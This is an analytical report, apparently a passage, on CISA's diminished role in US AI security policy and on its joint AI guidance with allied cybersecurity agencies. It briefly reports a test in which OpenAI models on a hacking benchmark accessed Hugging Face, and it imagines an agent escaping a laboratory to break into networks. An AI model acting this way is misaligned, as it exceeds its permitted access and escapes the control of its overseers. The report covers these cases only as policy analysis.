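In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" to modernize federal systems. This statement is too general to address the experts' objection, which was about who would deal with the operators. CISA did not respond when Axios asked for comment in May.

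CISA may be involved even though press accounts don't mention it, because journalists mostly name a task force's leaders. Its staff could be working on a subcommittee without any announcement, or DHS could speak for the agency at meetings. A place on a membership list would also be little proof of influence, since Andersen took part in the calls in May and apparently changed nothing. Classified work, such as the tests of models' hacking abilities, is even harder to follow from outside. The best evidence of CISA's influence would be a decision that changed after its advice, but governments rarely publish such information.

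NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on incidents involving AI agents on 16 October, the day after the task force's first official meeting. This is an encouraging sign that CISA was still a normal partner in technical work that month, even though it was missing from the most visible policy group.

### A proposal to put CISA in charge

Some outsiders want CISA to have a larger role. In August 2026, ARI, which had welcomed CAISI a year earlier, urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency for cyber threats. CyberScoop reports that the proposal, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, defines the sector broadly to include companies that develop and run AI, the models and their weights, data centers, specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users.

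Their main argument is that many services now depend on a few models, so an attacker who disabled or corrupted one could cause trouble for banks, power companies and public offices at the same time. They also argue that the United States has more to lose than other countries because AI companies and their computing power are concentrated there. Physical attacks are also a concern, since Iranian drones have already hit Amazon data centers.

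Maksimov gave CyberScoop three reasons for choosing CISA: it has a legal duty to protect infrastructure, it already manages eight sectors, and it is used to problems that cross sectors. None of these depends on AI expertise, which has been the agency's weak point since it lost its chief AI officer. But a sector's lead agency has to know the companies, warn them and help them recover. It does not have to test models, and CAISI could keep doing that.

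The designation brings federal services, often free, such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop he expected frontier models to get this status eventually, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. The space and cloud computing industries have made similar requests, however, and Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over who leads on AI. The Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent under Trump and would have reason to resist.

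The proposal shows that at least one policy group still considers CISA the natural choice for lead agency, but it is not evidence that the administration agrees. The proposal would also make CISA responsible for another large industry after the agency has lost a third of its staff. Without more money, CISA might be slow to respond to AI companies.

### Did the work move or shrink?

The table compares who led each AI security function in roughly the last year of the Biden administration with who leads it now. This comparison tests a possible defense of the new arrangement, that the work moved to better-placed bodies and did not shrink.

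| Function | Lead before January 2025 | Lead in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified testing of advanced models | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, the same body |
| Deciding which models are unusually good at hacking | No comparable process in the roadmap | NSA |
| Coordinating work on flaws found with AI | CISA, as part of its work on all software flaws | Treasury |
| Guidance on AI incidents | CISA | CAISSI, NSA and CISA |
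| AI guidance for infrastructure operators | CISA and DHS | CISA, with allies |
| Coordinating policy on AI risks to infrastructure | DHS, with CISA | White House task force |
| Yearly AI risk assessments for each sector | Sector agencies, with CISA | None |
| Permanent board of outside experts on AI in infrastructure | DHS | None |
| Collecting and passing on warnings about attacks on AI | CISA, through JCDC.AI | Unclear |
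| Pressing AI makers to build secure products | CISA | No clear lead |

Work on flaws, incident guidance and policy coordination have all moved at least partly, and each has an identifiable owner. The work on flaws may have grown, since the Treasury's clearinghouse is a new system for a problem that has become much larger.

The government's testing of AI models is not evidence that CISA's work moved to other agencies. CISA did not run the AI Safety Institute, and the roadmap included no process like NSA's. The government does more testing than before, but testing cannot replace what CISA used to do for a water utility. A utility manager gets little help from NSA's measurement of a model's hacking ability unless somebody turns the result into advice or a warning.

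Most of the functions without a clear owner, such as the yearly assessments and the expert board, would help these operators. The report from the president's science advisers may address some of the same topics as the old assessments, but it is one report on three broad subjects. The Energy Department and the other sector agencies could also continue assessments on their own initiative, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

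The claim is therefore true of testing and high-level policy, and mostly false of direct help to operators. The task force could still close part of the gap, because one of its subcommittees is supposed to coordinate with operators. But its 120 days end in February 2027, and companies that have just become familiar with the subcommittee will then need another contact. CISA is the obvious candidate, and the handover would be easier if its staff had been involved from the start.

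## Coordination with allied cybersecurity agencies

CISA has lost influence in Washington, but it still signs AI security guidance with foreign agencies. From November 2023 to early December 2026, US agencies signed at least eight such guides with allies, three before President Trump took office and five after. Fewer countries sign now than in November 2023, but nearly all of that drop had happened by April 2024, under President Biden.

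### Who led and who signed

The table covers AI security guides with signatories from at least two countries, plus a statement that the leaders of the Five Eyes agencies published in June 2026. The country counts include the United States when a US agency signed.

| Date | Subject | Lead | US signatories | Other signatories | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | Building secure AI systems | UK, with CISA | CISA, NSA, FBI | Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, UK | 18 |
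| 23 January 2024 | Using AI systems safely | Australia | CISA, NSA, FBI | Australia, Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, UK | 11 |
| 15 April 2024 | Running AI systems that others built | NSA | NSA, CISA, FBI | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | 5 |
| February 2025 | Cyber risks of AI | France | None | France, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, UK | 19 |
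| May 2025 | Protecting the data behind AI systems | Probably NSA | NSA, CISA, FBI | Australia, New Zealand, UK | 4 |
| December 2025 | AI in operational technology | CISA and Australia | CISA, NSA, FBI | Australia, Canada, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, UK | 7 |
| March 2026 | AI supply chains | Australia | NSA | Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, UK | 8 |
| 1 May 2026 | Adopting AI agents | Probably Australia | CISA, NSA | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | 5 |
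| 12 May 2026 | Listing the components of AI systems | Italy and Germany | CISA | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, with the European Commission | 7 |
| 22 June 2026 | Leaders' statement on frontier AI | Not stated | NSA, CISA | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | 5 |

Which agencies led these documents is less certain than which signed them, because several documents only list their authors. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists NSA first. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide to AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists the Australian agency first, and CISA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both list that agency first among their partners. This is decent evidence of an Australian lead, since agencies usually put themselves first when they can.

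The number of participating countries fell from 18 to 11 to 5 over the first three guides, all within five months. Guides that a US agency has signed since January 2025 have involved between four and eight countries. The coalition therefore shrank to the Five Eyes before the change of administration, and later guides brought back Germany, Japan, South Korea and others.

The November 2023 guide is also a poor baseline for judging the later ones. The NCSC launched it at an event for about 100 industry and government partners, and presented it as a continuation of the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted a few weeks earlier. There is also less reason for agencies from Chile or Nigeria to co-sign a data security guide for defence contractors than a set of general principles.

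Ten of the 17 foreign countries that signed the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* have signed at least one AI guide with a US agency since January 2025, but Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, Nigeria, Norway and Poland have not. The Netherlands, which was not among the 17, has signed the guide on operational technology that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote.

Canada did not sign the May 2025 data guide, which is the only gap in Five Eyes participation. The other three partners signed it, and Canada has signed every later guide in the table. Its absence could reflect a political dispute, but it could equally mean that the responsible Canadian office was busy with other work.

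CISA can still bring many countries together on work that is not specific to AI. In July 2026 it updated its advice on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. Agencies from 13 other countries, including Czechia and Poland, co-authored CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Britain was not among them, for no obvious reason. CISA had published a draft for comment in August 2025 and then revised it. The advice applies to all software, including AI, so it does not belong in the table, but it is good evidence that a smaller CISA can run a long international project.

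### Has the drafting moved abroad?

US agencies led or co-led two of the three guides published before 2025 and both of those published in 2025. Agencies from Australia, Italy and Germany led the three guides that US agencies co-signed in 2026. If the drafting has moved abroad, it moved about a year after the inauguration, but three guides are a small sample. Australia had already led a guide in January 2024, and Britain hasn't led one since 2023.

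Of the eight guides that don't list CISA, only the March 2026 guide on AI supply chains lists another US agency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published it on 16 October 2025, apparently alone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) then revised and expanded it with seven partner agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists NSA as the only American partner.

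The DHS shutdown is a likelier explanation for CISA's absence from the guide than Australia no longer regarding CISA as a necessary partner. The guide came out during the shutdown, when CISA had planned to develop no guidance. NSA could sign because it belongs to the Department of Defense, which the shutdown did not affect.

The next two guides, on AI agents and AI components, came out within two weeks of the shutdown's end, which also fits that explanation. Experts had finished their work on the components guide in February. The partners may have held both guides until CISA could sign them, which would suggest that they still valued its endorsement. But three months is also a normal time for seven governments to approve a document.

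#### CISA's contribution to the G7 text

The guide to AI components, which comes from the G7's cybersecurity working group, is the best available evidence that CISA does more for joint guidance than add its seal. The group outlined the idea in June 2025 in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025), which Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI) posted on its website. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), its experts met from August 2025 to February 2026 and agreed by consensus on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain. The guide has seven groups of entries, covering subjects such as models, datasets and infrastructure.

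Italy and Germany led the G7's work on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI congratulated both countries on negotiating it. But the entries that describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, version and digital signature, are defined nearly as they are in CISA's July 2026 document, often word for word. CISA had released the draft of that document in the same month that the G7 experts started. The G7 group most likely adopted CISA's wording. CISA may instead have copied some of the G7's wording into its July document, but in either case its staff and the G7 experts were working from a common text.

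CISA also left the extra entries that AI systems need out of its own guide and referred readers to the G7 guide for them. This close technical cooperation took place while CISA was losing staff. It brought the number of AI guides CISA co-signed with allies after January 2025 to four, compared with three before.

CISA has long specialised in SBOMs, however, so the overlap may be unusually large. No comparable overlap is visible for the guide to AI agents.

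### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies published a joint warning about frontier AI in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected the most advanced models to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

They addressed boards and executives instead of engineers. They wanted them to treat cybersecurity as a core business risk, give their security chiefs authority and money, and make sure that their defences would hold up in a real incident. They also listed five practical steps:

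- Remove unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need to be exposed.
- Install security updates faster, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
- Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, and check those permissions regularly.
- Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

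The leaders admitted that none of this was new. They added that organizations should use AI to defend themselves, for instance by finding flaws earlier and noticing unusual behaviour.

They also wrote that secure by design had to become standard practice rather than an aspiration. CISA's own November alert left out software makers, so allied texts may be sustaining a principle that the agency now promotes less on its own.

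Nick Andersen of CISA and David Imbordino, who heads cybersecurity at NSA, signed for the United States. The other countries had one signatory each: Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for Britain. Andersen was only acting director, but CISA evidently still took part at the highest level.

*Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) described the group's statement as a rare call to action. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* noted that the leaders cited no secret sources for their forecast. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the five countries had pooled intelligence about AI or only agreed on public information.

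A year and a half into Trump's term, the leaders called their partnership "deep and transparent" and described the way they share threat information as critical to their collective security. Allied officials endorsed that description of working with the United States, but it isn't an independent assessment, because Andersen and Imbordino signed the same sentence. A British or Australian official with doubts about CISA would also have been unlikely to raise them there.

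### Guidance without the United States

The largest group in the table has no American member. In February 2025, for an AI summit in Paris, the French agency ANSSI published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) with partners from 18 countries. The signatories included Britain, Canada and India. The document covers mostly the same risks as the earlier joint guides: poisoned training data, attacks through suppliers, and AI systems that give intruders access to everything connected to them.

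The missing US signature is weak evidence that allies had begun to manage without Washington. The document came out less than three weeks after the inauguration, so the partners must have done most of the work while Biden was president. His officials may have declined to join, or the new ones may not have had time to approve the text. Australia, New Zealand and Japan did not sign either. ANSSI also wrote that the analysis built on the November 2023 guidelines, which CISA had co-published.

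ANSSI recommended more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, with a clear division of responsibilities. The October 2026 practices on AI incidents brought the two kinds of organization together in the United States.

#### Australia's notices of 2026

Australia has published the most on its own. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses* (2026) dates three of Australia's notices on frontier AI to 9 April, 30 April and 13 July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's longer guide, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), appeared on 6 July and sorts its recommendations into immediate, short-, medium- and long-term actions. It is for governments, infrastructure operators and large companies, and it warns that attackers may use AI to develop a working attack within hours. CISA published its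 own alert on AI-driven attacks almost five months later, though it dealt with particular toolkits CISA had seen in use.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a test in which OpenAI's models, while working on a benchmark of hacking ability, accessed Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. The US agencies published their practices for such incidents twelve weeks later. This gap somewhat overstates how much faster Australia was, because a notice takes days to write, while the US practices contain a full set of definitions and procedures.

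In September the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) turned to the software around AI agents in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. ASD had explained in July that a harness is the layer built around one or more models that handles planning, tool use, checking results and coordination between agents. Two systems with the same model can therefore carry quite different risks. The subject follows directly from the joint guide of May 2026.

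### Guidance without allies

US agencies have also published AI security guidance without foreign signatories. On 8 September 2026, NSA announced an advisory with the FBI and CISA about Chinese companies that copy American AI models by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Five weeks later, the Commerce Department's center, NSA and CISA published the October practices on AI incidents. CISA was the November alert's only author, but it credited a Canadian contribution.

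Each of these has a fairly innocent explanation. The distillation advisory protects American companies from Chinese competitors, so allies had less reason to sign. The October practices are mainly for developers of the most capable agents, most of whom are American, and the agencies wrote them quickly after a summer of incidents. Foreign agencies would also have had to adopt the new term "super intelligence" or argue about it.

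The October practices are nonetheless the clearest case of a missed opportunity. The five countries had written about agents together in May, but by autumn Australia and the United States were publishing on agents separately. Yet an agent that escapes an American laboratory can break into an Australian network as easily as an American one. Other governments may well want to tell an American developer what to report and to whom.

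### Solo guidance before 2025

Solo publication was already normal before 2025. On a list that CISA displayed in autumn 2025, three of the six AI publications were joint and three were its own, all from before the inauguration. The same was true abroad:

- The Dutch intelligence service AIVD published advice on developing AI systems securely in 2023.
- France issued recommendations on generative AI in September 2024, and wrote about AI coding assistants with Germany that year.
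- Singapore published guidelines for securing AI systems in 2024, with a companion guide.
- Britain drafted a voluntary code of practice for AI security.

France has continued in the same way. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists an August 2025 guide on applying "zero trust", the principle that no user or program gets access by default, to systems based on language models. ANSSI classes the guide as an international publication that it co-led.

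The British code is the most ambitious of these, because the government wanted to make it an international standard. According to the technology ministry's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the code is based on the November 2023 guidelines. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to Singapore's guidelines and to the US-led April 2024 guide, which it attributes to CISA, although NSA led it.

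An agency therefore signs a joint text, adapts it to its own laws and industries, and later brings what it has learned into the next joint text. For example, the Australian guide to AI supply chains began as a national document and was backed by eight countries within five months. The pace of Australia's own work is new in 2026, and faster AI models explain it at least as well as distrust of Washington does.

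### Insulated from politics, or hedging against it

One view is that technical cooperation is insulated from politics because the specialists who write the guides have worked together for years, the guides are not binding, and attackers use the same flaws in every country. The record mostly supports this. Allied agencies continued to sign guides with CISA and NSA after January 2025, the guides' topics followed changes in the technology, and the G7 experts reached consensus with CISA during a year when the agency had no confirmed director.

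Domestic politics can still affect this coordination. CISA was apparently left off a joint guide because of the DHS shutdown, and Trump's order on vocabulary changed the language of US documents within weeks. Although neither had anything to do with allies, both made the United States slightly harder to work with.

The opposing view is that allies are preparing to rely less on the United States. France has assembled a larger group without the United States than Britain once assembled with it, Italy and Germany have led a G7 project, and Australia can evidently cover a new AI threat on its own. When CISA could not sign in March 2026, the others went ahead without it.

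All this shows that allies could write the guidance without CISA. It is much weaker evidence that they intend to, because they had most of these abilities before 2025 and have kept inviting US agencies. A government that was hedging would probably take steps that barely show in published guidance. It might hire analysts to replace American threat reports, or set up a channel without the United States for sharing data on AI attacks.

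Replacing CISA as a co-author would also be easier than replacing American knowledge of the most capable AI models. Of the 17 outside organizations that contributed to the guidelines of November 2023, 15 were American, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The exceptions were the Alan Turing Institute and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Allied agencies depend on such firms to learn how the most capable models behave and fail. They can ask the firms directly, as Britain did in 2023, but the US government now has a formal framework for early access to new models. Commenting on the Five Eyes statement, Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point told Muncaster that no single country could deal with the threat alone. His company sells security products, but the allies' dependence on a few American developers supports his point.

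### Evidence of private exchange

Signatures on joint guides are weak evidence of daily contact between agencies, which matters more to the victim of an attack than a guide does. CISA could sign every guide and still have nobody available to answer a call from London about an attack in progress, or it could leave one unsigned while its analysts exchanged data with Canberra every hour.

The most direct measure of coordination would be how many hours pass between CISA finding a new AI toolkit on a federal network and the British and Canadian agencies receiving its technical traces, compared with 2024. The agencies must have the records to calculate this, and could publish an average without revealing secrets. The number of liaison officers they post to each other would also be informative, particularly if CISA has recalled some of its own.

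Early drafts of the guides, with each agency's comments, would show who did the work. Freedom of information requests might produce some of them, perhaps more easily in Canada or Australia than from an understaffed US agency. When earlier national versions exist, comparing texts is an easier substitute, as with the two SBOM documents.

In the meantime, the dates of public warnings give a rough indication of coordination. When several agencies warn about the same new attack on the same day, they have almost certainly talked beforehand. CISA's alert of November 2026 linked to earlier British and Canadian warnings, which could reflect close contact, but CISA staff could also have found those warnings on the agencies' websites.

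The best measure of the partnership on frontier AI is whether British and Australian specialists see the results of the classified US hacking tests before a model's release. This information is the hardest to get elsewhere, and specialists who have to wait for the public version have a practical reason to build their own tests.
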